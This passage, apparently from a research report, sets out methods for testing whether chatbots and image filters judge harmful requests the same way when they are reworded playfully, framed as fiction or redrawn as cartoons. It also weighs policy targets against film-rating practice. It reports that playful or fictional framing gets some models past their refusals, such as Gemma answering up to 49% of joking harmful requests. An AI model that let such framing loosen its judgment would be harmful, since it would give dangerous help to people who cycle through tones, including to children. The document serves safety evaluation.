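At least one of the failures could be fixed. OpenAI suspended the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, the day after PIRG published its 2025 findings, and the maker temporarily stopped selling the toy. By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It was still a talking teddy bear, so a toy can evidently stop giving a particular piece of dangerous advice without losing its friendly character.

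## Measuring stability across registers

The toy tests and most earlier studies did not compare the same request in two registers while keeping everything else constant. Methods for doing this already exist in software testing, psychology and statistics. The main difficulty is that almost any rewording changes some of a model's decisions, so a study has to show that playful rewording changes more of them than plain rewording does, or shifts them consistently in one direction.

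### Invariance tests from software

Software testers often don't know the correct output for an input, but they may know how two outputs should relate. For example, a flight search should never return more results when the user lowers the maximum price. Metamorphic testing checks relationships like this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted it to language models in two forms. In an invariance test, the researcher changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a place name in a sentence the model must rate as positive or negative. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a known direction.

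A register-invariance test changes the tone of a request and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. It doesn't require anyone to settle whether the shed request is harmful, because a chatbot that refuses the flat version and answers the joking one is inconsistent either way.

The method is unreliable when a rewrite changes more than it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogues 191 relations of this kind and reports roughly 561,000 tests based on 36 of them. False alarms, in which the test flags correct behavior as an error, remained a major problem.

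A model can also pass an invariance test by refusing everything. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat different groups in Iraq alike, guards against this by reporting the model's response rate alongside every measure of equal treatment. A register study needs the same safeguard, which harmless requests can provide.

### Eight versions of each request

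The full design starts from the four versions of the shed request: with a playful tone, with a fictional pretext, with both, and with neither. Each harmful request also has a harmless twin that uses much of the same vocabulary. The shed request's twin could ask how to free a rusty padlock when the owner has the key. The twin appears in the same four versions, which makes eight in all.

| Comparison | What it measures |
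|---|---|
| Plain and playful, no story | The effect of register alone |
| No story and story, both plain | The effect of a fictional pretext alone |
| The register effect inside a story and outside one | Whether the pretext changes the effect of register |
| Harmful requests and their harmless twins | Whether the model became more lenient about everything |

The story versions should add a story and nothing else, because the comics and fanfiction added tasks and settings too.

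Differences in text length can also distort comparisons. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) combined harmful and harmless example texts with each of two kinds of instruction, and subtracted the instruction's effect on the harmless texts from its effect on the harmful ones. But as the paper acknowledges, the harmless texts averaged only 17 or 18 words and the harmful ones 33 or 34, so this comparison alone couldn't rule out an effect of length.

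Cisneros-Velarde's method left each request unchanged, so it would hold the hazardous words constant. Comparing the playful passage with a neutral one of the same length would control for length. This method can't test a tone that runs through the whole request, such as baby talk. To test that, researchers would need to vary vocabulary separately from tone by writing each tone with both blunt and soft words, which doubles the number of versions.

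### Checking the pairs and the replies

People should compare the versions before any model receives them, mainly to check whether a full answer to each would give a reader the same information. They should also note whether one version is vaguer or hints at secrecy, and whether the playful version reads as playful.

Unchecked prompt pairs are often faulty. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to write 40% to 50% of their templates in both standard Arabic and Iraqi dialect, to separate the effect of register from the effect of the group a request mentions. When they reviewed a first batch of 58 items, 24 of the 25 item groups failed at least one check. Some prompts revealed what the test was measuring, some word swaps broke Arabic grammar, and the total included some dialect versions that nobody had written. They had not yet tested any model with this early draft.

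In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation, as a live user's message or simply as a request. They wrote two paraphrases of each request, paired each paraphrase with all three descriptions, collected seven replies to each version, and hid the description from the grader. A register study could copy most of this, but hiding the request from the grader would not be enough, because a playful reply would still reveal the tone. The grader would need instructions to judge content, and people would need to label a sample of replies in each register to measure the grader's errors.

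Burnat and Davidson's pilot had only 20 requests, but it shows how much results can depend on the grader. The first grader's labels put OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's refusal rate at 59.3% when the prompt mentioned an evaluation and 47.5% with the neutral description, and showed most of the other models responding differently to the change in wording. When Llama Guard 3 regraded all 5,040 replies, most of those differences between models were no longer statistically significant. Burnat and Davidson explain that the first grader labeled whether the reply helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard labeled whether it contained unsafe material. Researchers should choose which of these to measure before they collect any replies.

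### Noise and ordinary rewording

A model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times each at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the replies are. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, the label changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

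These figures are higher than the noise floor as defined here, because Larsen compared five runs and the noise floor is based on two. If five runs don't all agree, between 40% and 80% of the pairs of runs disagree. Llama 3.1 8B's 23.6% therefore corresponds to a noise floor of roughly 9% to 19%. Some of that disagreement comes from the grader, which sometimes gave identical replies different labels.

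Larsen also found that requests with obviously hazardous words got slightly more consistent decisions. Decisions on a playful version with softer words could therefore vary more from run to run than decisions on the plain version, so researchers should repeat both. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Repeating the same input doesn't show how a model reacts to rewording in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

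The same team then tested two Llama models on decisions about patients' care, editing either the patient's gender or the writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed a change greater than the noise between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 changes were no greater than the change from paraphrasing. Only a "colourful" style, with exclamations and words such as "really", had a detectably greater effect than paraphrasing, and only on the smaller model. This style is the closest of the edits to a playful register, though the decisions were medical rather than harm judgments.

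A paraphrase makes a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the playful version does. For one medical decision, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. The paraphrase must also keep the meaning, or the baseline will be too high and may hide a real effect of tone.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that their method could detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time. A register study could run a similar check by adding a safety reminder, which should clearly affect refusals.

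### Moral verdicts on retold disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how a noise floor works in practice. The study used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault, first from the original posts and then from edited versions. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Viewpoint edits retold the dispute in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

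| Model | Identical text, three runs | Surface edits | Changed viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits (7.5%) is within the noise, while the effect of viewpoint (24.3%) is well above it. The conclusion about viewpoint holds for every model. The conclusion about surface edits is less secure, because they changed GPT-4.1's verdicts at almost twice the rate of its noise floor.

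DeepSeek's figures also point to a problem with the comparison, because its verdicts seem to have changed more often when the text stayed the same than when it was edited. This is probably because the noise column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the other columns compare a single run with the majority verdict, which gives a model fewer chances to disagree. A fair noise floor would compare one more run of the original text with that majority. It would be lower, so surface edits may have had a small effect beyond noise.

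The viewpoint result is relevant to register because van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that third-person retellings also led to more confident explanations. However, they acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can alter how responsible someone seems. Also, none of the edits was playful. Two people checked 100 edited disputes and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check.

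The paper also describes the instructions inconsistently, once as identical across conditions and once as tailored to each format. If the instructions differed, they could explain part of the 24.3%, because in the same study, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts.

### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers send a model 200 harmful requests, each in a plain and a playful version with no story. The model answers 20 of the plain versions and 38 of the playful ones.

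| | Playful version answered | Playful version refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version answered | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Plain version refused | 26 | 154 | 180 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

Two cells of the table contain the flips. Let *a* be the number of requests that flip towards answering when the tone becomes playful (26), *r* the number that flip towards refusing (8), and *N* the number of pairs (200). Then:

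- flip rate = (*a* + *r*) ÷ *N* = 34 ÷ 200 = 17%
- net shift = (*a* − *r*) ÷ *N* = 18 ÷ 200 = 9 percentage points

The net shift measures how far the changes favour answering, which the flip rate doesn't show. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods using a net shift calculated the same way, by subtracting the number of cases a new method breaks from the number it fixes.

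McNemar's test shows whether the net shift could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 166 requests with the same outcome in both versions. If tone had no overall direction, each of the 34 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided *p* value is twice the probability of 26 or more heads in 34 tosses:

*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≥ 26), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with 34 trials and probability ½

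This gives about 0.003, so a split of 26 to 8 would be very unusual if tone were equally likely to shift a judgment in either direction. An approximate version of the test can disagree with the exact one in borderline cases. For one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers should decide in advance which version to use.

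If the noise floor is 5%, or about 10 of the 200 decisions, the observed 34 flips are well above it. Random noise adds flips in both directions, so it raises the flip rate but on average does not change the net shift. A plain paraphrase might still flip 15% of the decisions, which would make the 17% flip rate unremarkable. If those paraphrase flips went equally in both directions, the 9-point shift towards answering would still suggest an effect of tone.

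A net shift of zero doesn't prove stability either. If 17 requests had flipped each way, the flip rate would still be 17%, but *p* would be 1. Claude Haiku 4.5's film recommendations to teenagers showed a similar pattern. McNemar's test can't detect this kind of instability, so researchers also need to compare the flip rate with the noise floor and with the flip rate under plain paraphrasing.

If the researchers collect several replies to each version of a request, they should still treat the request as the unit of analysis. In Burnat and Davidson's pilot, one request accounted for 29 of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's 48 harmful replies. Counting those 29 replies as independent evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

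### The same requests inside a story

Suppose the researchers also put the 200 requests inside a story, and the model answers 30% of the plainly told versions and 41% of the playful ones. Playfulness raises the answer rate by 11 percentage points inside the story and 9 outside it, so the story seems to strengthen the effect slightly.

The result reverses when measured by the odds of an answer, which are the number of requests answered divided by the number refused. Playfulness raises the odds from 20:180 to 38:162 without a story, a factor of 2.1, and from 30:70 to 41:59 inside the story, a factor of 1.6. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of these factors, which gives 0.75 without a story and 0.48 with one.

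Percentage points show how many extra harmful answers the playful tone produces, so they are the better scale for estimating the damage. Log-odds account for rates near 0% or 100% having less room to move, so they are often better for testing whether tone has the same influence in two settings. Researchers should choose the main scale in advance and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale. With only 200 requests, a 2-point difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

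### Sensitivity and leniency

The harmless twins help explain why the model answers harmful requests more often. Suppose it refuses 12% of the twins in plain form and 5% in playful form, both without a story. The playful tone has then made it more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, which could mean that it is worse at recognising harm or that it needs stronger signs of harm before refusing.

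Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a harmless twin counts as a false alarm. The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

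- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones better. A higher *c* means it refuses less readily.

| | Plain | Playful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 81% |
| Harmless twins refused | 12% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

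Sensitivity barely changes, but the criterion rises considerably. In this example, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as before but is more lenient. If it had still refused 12% of the playful twins, sensitivity would have fallen to 2.05, and the better explanation would have been that playfulness made harm harder to recognise.

If we treat the four rates as independent, the 200 twins give rough 95% intervals of −0.4 to +0.5 for the change in sensitivity and +0.2 to +0.7 for the change in criterion. The data clearly show greater leniency, but they don't rule out a moderate loss or gain in sensitivity.

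*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 models. It varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) rather than the tone of the request. The type of system prompt affected the criterion much more than sensitivity. The criterion averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Sensitivity ranged only from about 2.25 to 2.46 across the types of prompt.

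A playful tone might work similarly. Qwen3.5-4B became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues added words such as "whimsical". Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their results for the newest models are tentative.

In a small sample, a model may refuse every harmful request, which makes *z* infinite, so the formulas fail. The usual remedy is to add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total, so 30 refusals out of 30 become 30.5 out of 31. With so few requests, this correction can noticeably affect the result.

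### Eleven tries at one request

A researcher may want to test many playful wordings, as Panda and Rai did with their eleven tones. Suppose a model answers any harmful request 5% of the time at random, whatever its tone. If *p* is the chance of an answer on one try, the chance of at least one answer in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For eleven tries, this is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Comparing eleven playful tries with one plain try would therefore show a rise from 5% to 43%, even though tone had no effect.

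The 43% is an upper limit for a model whose average rate is 5%. If the model always answered the same 5% of requests and always refused the rest, eleven tries would still produce answers to only 5%. Real models fall somewhere between these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% across most settings of a Llama 2 model, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. The second rate rose because more requests had gained a small chance of success.

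Researchers therefore can't correct an any-of-n rate with the formula alone. They also need to send eleven plain wordings of each request and compare the any-of-eleven rates for the plain and playful wordings. They should report the rate for each playful wording separately too.

Flip rates can have the same problem. *Guarding the Meaning* counts a safety classifier as inconsistent on a reply if even one paraphrase gets a different label. Its tests include replies rewritten in four styles: pirate talk, an overly dramatic voice, Shakespearean English and legal language. The first two are rare examples of playful styles in such tests. For replies that Granite Guardian 8B had confidently labelled safe, the flip rate was 0.06% with ordinary paraphrases and 18.9% with the four styles. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it rose from 0.25% to 6.5%.

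These increases are probably too large to come only from a different number of tries, but the styles appear together, so pirate talk may have contributed little. The original labels were "safe", so the flips made the classifiers stricter. After training on ordinary paraphrases, the flip rates for confidently safe replies in the four styles rose to 26.9% for Granite Guardian and 10.0% for Llama Guard. The rates fell for replies that the classifiers had confidently labelled unsafe, so a single average would have hidden these opposite changes.

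### Photographs and cartoons

*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) describes a framework for metamorphic testing of image moderation software. To test cartoon style, researchers could take a photograph of invented people in a harmful scene and redraw it as a cartoon with an image editor. A matching harmless image would show the same people with the dangerous element replaced, such as a rolling pin instead of a knife.

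The photograph also needs a second version, still a photograph, with the same content but different lighting or framing. This serves the same purpose as a plain paraphrase of a text, and the oil-painting experiment by Qu and colleagues lacked it. It matters more for pictures than for text because many image classifiers give the same file the same score every time, so even a trivial edit could appear to have an effect.

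Researchers could test the two kinds of check in an image generator separately. They could test the picture check by sending it finished pictures directly, so that the prompt has no influence. They could test the prompt check by asking for the same scene as a photograph and as a cartoon.

People would need to compare what happens in the photograph and the cartoon, who is hurt and how much injury is visible, because redrawing often removes blood or simplifies a wound, which makes the scene milder as well as changing its style. They should also check that any written instructions are still legible. The classifier's decision on instructions should be the same for both versions. A policy may allow more gore in a cartoon, in which case a directional test would be more suitable, checking only that the cartoon never gets a stricter decision than the photograph.

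Human labels are also the best standard for judging what a generator produces, but people don't always agree. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the two people who labelled the pictures scored 0.786 out of 1 for agreement before they discussed their differences. A style study should report agreement separately for photographs and cartoons, because people may disagree more about whether a cartoon is harmful.

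### When no difference appears

Suppose a smaller study of the invented model uses only 50 pairs. Six requests flip towards answering and two towards refusing, so the net shift is 8 points, nearly the same as before. But the exact *p* value is 0.29, far from statistically significant. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, so the result doesn't show that the model is register-invariant.

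*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible must first say how large an effect would matter. They then run an equivalence test, which usually checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the range they consider negligible. With a range of −5 to +5 points, the small study would fail this test because its interval runs from about −1 to +17. The study rules out a shift much above 17 points, but not one of 10 or 15.

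The choice of range needs a practical reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare models and repeated the test with 3 and 7. Five points made sense there because the stronger and weaker groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart. For harmful requests, 5 points may be too wide. If a model answers 1% of plainly worded harmful requests, a 5-point range would allow playful wording to multiply that rate by six.

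Very large studies have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. It therefore reports the narrowest range that the data support, instead of a pass or fail against a chosen limit, so that readers can decide whether the remaining effect matters.

The number of pairs a study needs depends heavily on how often decisions flip. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated that if 15 of 50 pairs flipped, they could reliably detect only a split of about 84 to 16 or more extreme. Burnat and Davidson estimated that their comparisons would need 103 to 884 requests.

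Showing equivalence can take more pairs. By a standard approximation, if the true net shift is zero and 5% of decisions flip, a study needs about 170 pairs for an 80% chance of confirming that the shift is within 5 percentage points. If 17% flip, as in the worked example, it needs about 580. Confirming that the shift is within 2 points would take more than 1,000 pairs even at the lower flip rate, which is more than any of the three collections in the humour study contains.

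## Whether stability is the right target

A model that passed an equivalence test would judge harm almost identically in plain and playful registers. Whether developers should want that depends on the kind of harm. Most people would judge a cartoon cat hitting a dog with a frying pan differently from a realistic film of one man doing the same to another. The case for judging both registers alike is stronger for dangerous instructions.

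### Why instructions should get the same judgment in any tone

The simplest argument for stability is that the harm instructions can cause doesn't depend on their tone. A cheerful explanation of a dangerous method could injure just as many people as the plain explanation a chatbot refuses to give.

A rule that varies with tone is also easy to exploit, because anyone can change the tone of a request. In the humour study, Gemma 3 27B answered none of the plain requests harmfully but up to 49% of the joking ones. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying tones until one works, so a system protects people only as well as it does in the tone it treats most leniently. The any-of-n rate is therefore a fair estimate of what a persistent person could obtain, although it exaggerates the effect of any one tone.

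One objection to stability as a target is that tone can be evidence of what a person intends. Someone who jokes about a padlock may be less likely to be a burglar than someone who asks flatly. But a playful tone can stop being a reassuring sign once a system relies on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 people who ask plainly mean harm (1%), compared with 5 of 2,000 who ask playfully (0.25%). If the system refuses only the plain requests, and 40 of the 100 find out and switch to a playful tone, then 45 of the 2,040 people asking playfully mean harm (2.2%).

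The risk that people will exploit a playful or childlike tone is a reason for a chatbot not to become more lenient in response to it. That risk doesn't count against becoming stricter, because someone looking for a dangerous method gains nothing from a tone that makes the chatbot more careful.

### How film and game ratings treat style

Ratings boards deliberately let style affect their decisions about violence. In the UK, the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) gives films and videos their age ratings. The BBFC's *Guide to Violence* says that its examiners consider whether violence is stylised, comic, fantastical or realistic, along with how detailed and frequent it is. At U, the rating for all ages, a comic, animated or wholly unrealistic context can justify very mild violence. Three of its case studies show how much a comic tone can do:

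| Film | Violence | Comic element | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wonka* | A policeman repeatedly dunks the hero's head in a fountain | The policeman is inept and apologises | PG |
| *The Suicide Squad* | Stabbings, beheadings and bodies torn apart | Darkly comic tone, with imaginary creatures | 15 |
| *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* | A man slams a woman's head into walls and furniture until much of her face caves in | Incompetent attackers and outrageous humour | 18 |

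The BBFC treats tone as one of several considerations when rating films, and enough graphic detail can outweigh it. Humour helped keep *The Suicide Squad* at 15 instead of 18, but *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* was rated 18 because its violence was too brutal for humour to offset.

*Wonka* shows a different limit. The BBFC accepted that the scene was played for laughs, but still considered it too detailed for a U, partly because holding someone's head under water is dangerous. The BBFC also considers whether viewers could easily copy violent techniques, and is unlikely to give wrestling content a U or PG because audiences worry that children will imitate it. So even a ratings system that makes allowances for comic style can be stricter when a scene shows viewers how to do something harmful.

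The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates video games in North America. Under its *Ratings Guide*, a game rated Everyone may contain minimal cartoon or fantasy violence, while intense violence belongs in the Mature category, for ages 17 and up. The guide distinguishes between violence that players can easily tell apart from real life and violence that is graphic and looks realistic. It also has a separate label for discoloured or unrealistic blood.

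The ESRB's idea of cartoon violence involves the outcome as well as the drawing style. Game Developer's news report *ESRB Adds Four New Content Descriptors to Game Ratings* explains it as violence that leaves the character unharmed. A photograph of a stabbing redrawn as a cartoon wouldn't meet that description if the victim still died. An image-filter test that changes only the drawing style therefore leaves out part of what makes cartoon violence acceptable to a ratings board.

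Qu and colleagues left open whether unsafe pictures remain unsafe in an artistic form. The boards' practice suggests that style can reduce the harm of depicted violence without removing it. Other rules deliberately apply regardless of style. For example, company policies and the laws of some countries prohibit sexualised depictions of minors in both photographs and drawings.

Ratings boards also have more options than most filters. They can allow a film for adults and keep it from children, while a filter that labels everything safe or unsafe applies the same decision to everybody. A cartoon with PG-level content could reasonably be allowed in a general image generator and blocked in an app for three-year-olds.

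### Whether cartoon violence is milder for viewers

The boards' approach assumes that viewers find stylised violence less upsetting. Mitrofan, Paul and colleagues (2014), in *Aggression in children with behavioural/emotional difficulties*, found some support for this in interviews with 20 British children aged 8 to 12 who attended mental health services. The children felt scared or upset when they saw someone hurt in real life, but neutral about aggression on a screen, even when it was severe. They dismissed it as "just a game" or "just a cartoon". The study didn't compare cartoons with realistic films, so the children may have been distinguishing all fiction from real life.

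*Benign Violations*, by McGraw and Warren, offers a theory of humour that could explain why a comic tone has this effect. It argues that people laugh when they see something as both wrong and harmless, so a joke about violence encourages the audience to see the violence as harmless. That impression is correct for a cartoon cat that stands up again but would be false for a working method of hurting someone, which is one reason not to let a comic tone influence judgments about instructions.

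Violence that looks mild could still affect what children do. In *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*, Chang and Bushman (2019) randomly assigned pairs of children aged 8 to 12 to a version of the blocky building game Minecraft with guns, with swords or with no violence. One child in each pair played for 20 minutes while the other watched. The children then played in a room where a cabinet held two real, disabled handguns, and 220 of them found the guns.

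| Average or share | No violence | Swords | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How violent children found the game (0 to 4) | 0.47 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Touched a handgun | 44.3% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| Trigger pulls | 2.14 | 3.20 | 7.62 |
| Trigger pulls aimed at themselves or their partner | 0.14 | 1.41 | 3.05 |

The children rated even the gun version well below the middle of the violence scale, yet those who had seen it pulled the trigger at themselves or their partner far more often than those who had seen the non-violent version. Chang and Bushman estimated an 18-fold increase, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 153, because only 39 children pulled a trigger at all. The differences in touching the guns and in how long children held them were not statistically significant.

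Chang and Bushman varied the weapons but not the drawing style, so their results don't show whether a realistic game would have had a larger effect than a blocky one. They do suggest that a low rating for violence, even from children, doesn't reliably mean that children won't copy what they see.

A cartoon may encourage imitation by hiding the consequences. Education Week (1998) reported on a national study of American television that listed features likely to stimulate aggression in children, including an attractive attacker, violence that seems justified, and little harm to the victim. Barbara Wilson, one of the researchers, said that younger children have trouble telling televised fantasy from reality and so are more likely to imitate cartoon violence. Broadcasters questioned the findings.

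*UW prof finds TV ratings don't always alert parents* (Wolff, 1998) reports that Joanne Cantor, another researcher on the project, favoured a warning for parents on cartoons like one in which a cat hops up unhurt after being hit with a dustbin lid. In the ESRB's label, an unharmed victim is a sign of milder violence. The board and the researchers don't necessarily disagree, because an unharmed victim could make a scene both less frightening and more tempting to copy.

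Slapstick may also do little damage, at least to older children. In *Just a Joke?*, van der Wal, Pouwels and colleagues (2022) followed 165 adolescents for four years, covering ages 10 to 17. They analysed 12,920 scenes from the participants' favourite programmes and asked the participants how often they hit, insulted or excluded other people. A preference for programmes with more slapstick was unrelated to aggression, as was a preference for humour that belittles people.

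Van der Wal and colleagues expected a link, on the theory that jokes make aggression seem trivial and socially rewarding. Their result counts against a large effect in this age group. But they measured which programmes the adolescents liked, not how much slapstick they watched, and the 1998 warning was mainly about younger children.

Animation and comedy may also have different effects, so the review *Cartoon violence and aggression in youth* considers violent cartoons with and without comic elements. A later paper, *Effects of Animated Movies on the Aggression and Behavior Performance of Primary School Students*, cites earlier work that linked violent animation to more aggression when it lacked comedy. If that is right, a violent cartoon without comedy deserves less leniency than a funny one, and a filter that is lenient toward everything drawn relies on the wrong feature.

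Mitrofan and colleagues describe the wider evidence on screen violence as inconclusive. They cite a corrected correlation of 0.08 between violent media and aggression in children, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. A moderation system therefore has fairly good reason to treat cartoon violence as less distressing than realistic violence, but much less reason to assume that small children won't imitate it.

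### Where a cartoon style adds to the harm

In tobacco advertising, a cartoon style made the content worse. For about a decade, R.J. Reynolds advertised Camel cigarettes with a cartoon camel named Joe Camel, which critics said appealed to children. In a 1998 settlement with 46 US states, the largest cigarette companies agreed to stop using cartoons in advertising and packaging.

The settlement singled out the cartoon because the cartoon changed who would find the advertisement attractive, even though a photograph of an adult smoker could sell the same cigarettes with the same slogan. The Elsagate videos were likewise harmful partly because familiar characters drew small children to unsuitable material.

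A cigarette advertisement doesn't fit either of the usual kinds of harm perfectly. It gives no instructions, and seeing it may not distress anyone. The harm comes from persuading people to smoke. But like depiction harm, this harm depends on style and audience, so a system that ignored both would miss what was wrong with the Joe Camel ads.

### Four possible targets

Developers could aim for at least four different things:

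- full invariance, with the same judgment in every register;
- invariance for instructional harm only, so that judgments about depictions can vary;
- change in one direction, so that register can make a judgment stricter when a child may be present, but never more lenient;
- agreement with informed human judgment in each register, even if those judgments differ from one register to another.

The table applies each target to three cases, on the assumption that the system refuses the recipe in plain form, blocks a realistic picture of the same assault, and allows an ordinary cigarette advertisement for adults.

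| Target | Hazardous recipe in nursery style | Slapstick in a cartoon | Cigarette advertisement in a toddler's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full invariance | Must refuse | Must block | Must allow |
| Invariance for instructions only | Must refuse | May allow | May refuse |
| Change towards more care only | Must refuse | Must block | May refuse |
| Agreement with informed people | Refuse, if they check the method | Usually allow | Refuse for children, but possibly allow as parody |

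All four targets give the right result for the recipe, although the last does so only because it includes the word "informed". A person charmed by the rhyme might not notice that the method works, so someone with the relevant knowledge would have to check it.

A milder recipe shows the difference between the targets more clearly. Instructions for boiling sugar are fine for an adult cook, but a nursery-style version may reach a child who tries it alone. The chatbot might reasonably withhold the steps until an adult is there. That would be a failure under both full invariance and invariance for instructions, but acceptable under the one-way target.

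The one-way target, under which register can never make a judgment more lenient, fails for slapstick. An image filter that blocks a realistic assault would also have to block a cartoon cat with a frying pan. In their study of children's videos, Papadamou and colleagues found that every violent thumbnail from searches for ordinary cartoons belonged to a suitable video, which suggests how often such a filter would block suitable videos. Full invariance has the same problem unless the filter also allows the realistic assault.

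What full invariance requires for the cigarette advertisement depends on how the request is worded. If someone asks openly for an advertisement aimed at toddlers, the audience is part of the content, and a system could refuse the request in any register without violating full invariance. If only the round animals and bright colours suggest toddlers, full invariance requires the system to ignore those signs. The second and third targets would allow it either to refuse or to accept the request.

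Parody makes the case harder to judge. No cigarette company could openly use an advertisement aimed at toddlers, so a person who asks for one may well want to mock the industry. An informed person might accept the advertisement in a satirical magazine but reject it in a toddler's game. Agreement with human judgment is therefore a usable target only if the people judging know where the advertisement will appear.

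Combining targets would handle the three cases better than any single target. For instructions, register would never make a judgment more lenient, but could make it stricter when a child may be present. For depictions and advertising, the system would try to match informed human judgment for the likely audience. An item containing both, such as a cartoon with legible instructions, would have to pass both tests. OpenAI's image policies already work roughly like this, with separate rules for gore and for dangerous biological information.

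Separate rules for instructions and depictions are harder to test than simple invariance. Researchers can check the rule for instructions with matched pairs alone. For depictions, they also need people to label every version, so the quality of the test depends on how well those people agree.

### Whose judgment to match

People often disagree about how harmful a picture is. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate 1,000 images that AI systems generated from deliberately difficult prompts. Each person rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, on scales scored from 0 to 4. The table shows the average ratings.

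| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

(The last column comes from the paper, which apparently calculated it before rounding.)

Every ethnic group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups' average ratings also varied less for harm to others (1.04 to 1.24) than for harm to self (0.70 to 1.09). A system trained to match what people find harmful themselves would therefore depend more on who did the rating than one trained on what they expect to harm others.

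The paper reports that people were also more consistent when rating harm to themselves, but its agreement scores are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568). If the scores are right, asking about other people may give a steadier standard, possibly because people share an idea of what is generally considered offensive. Having that shared idea isn't the same as knowing what upsets anyone.

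Women's and men's ratings still differed by almost the same amount after Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, so the differences between groups weren't simply raters' reactions to pictures of people like themselves. Averaging everyone's ratings would hide such differences, and a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

The 5,372 written comments suggest that people judge a picture's look as well as its subject. One person thought an image resembled a video-game figurine and was less scary than its prompt sounded. That fits the idea that a toy-like style softens a picture, but it is a single comment, and the study didn't show the same scene in different styles. Other people found distorted faces disturbing even when nothing harmful was happening. For a picture of a man covered in red paint, 28 people chose "violent" as a reason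 for harm, although the red was described as paint.

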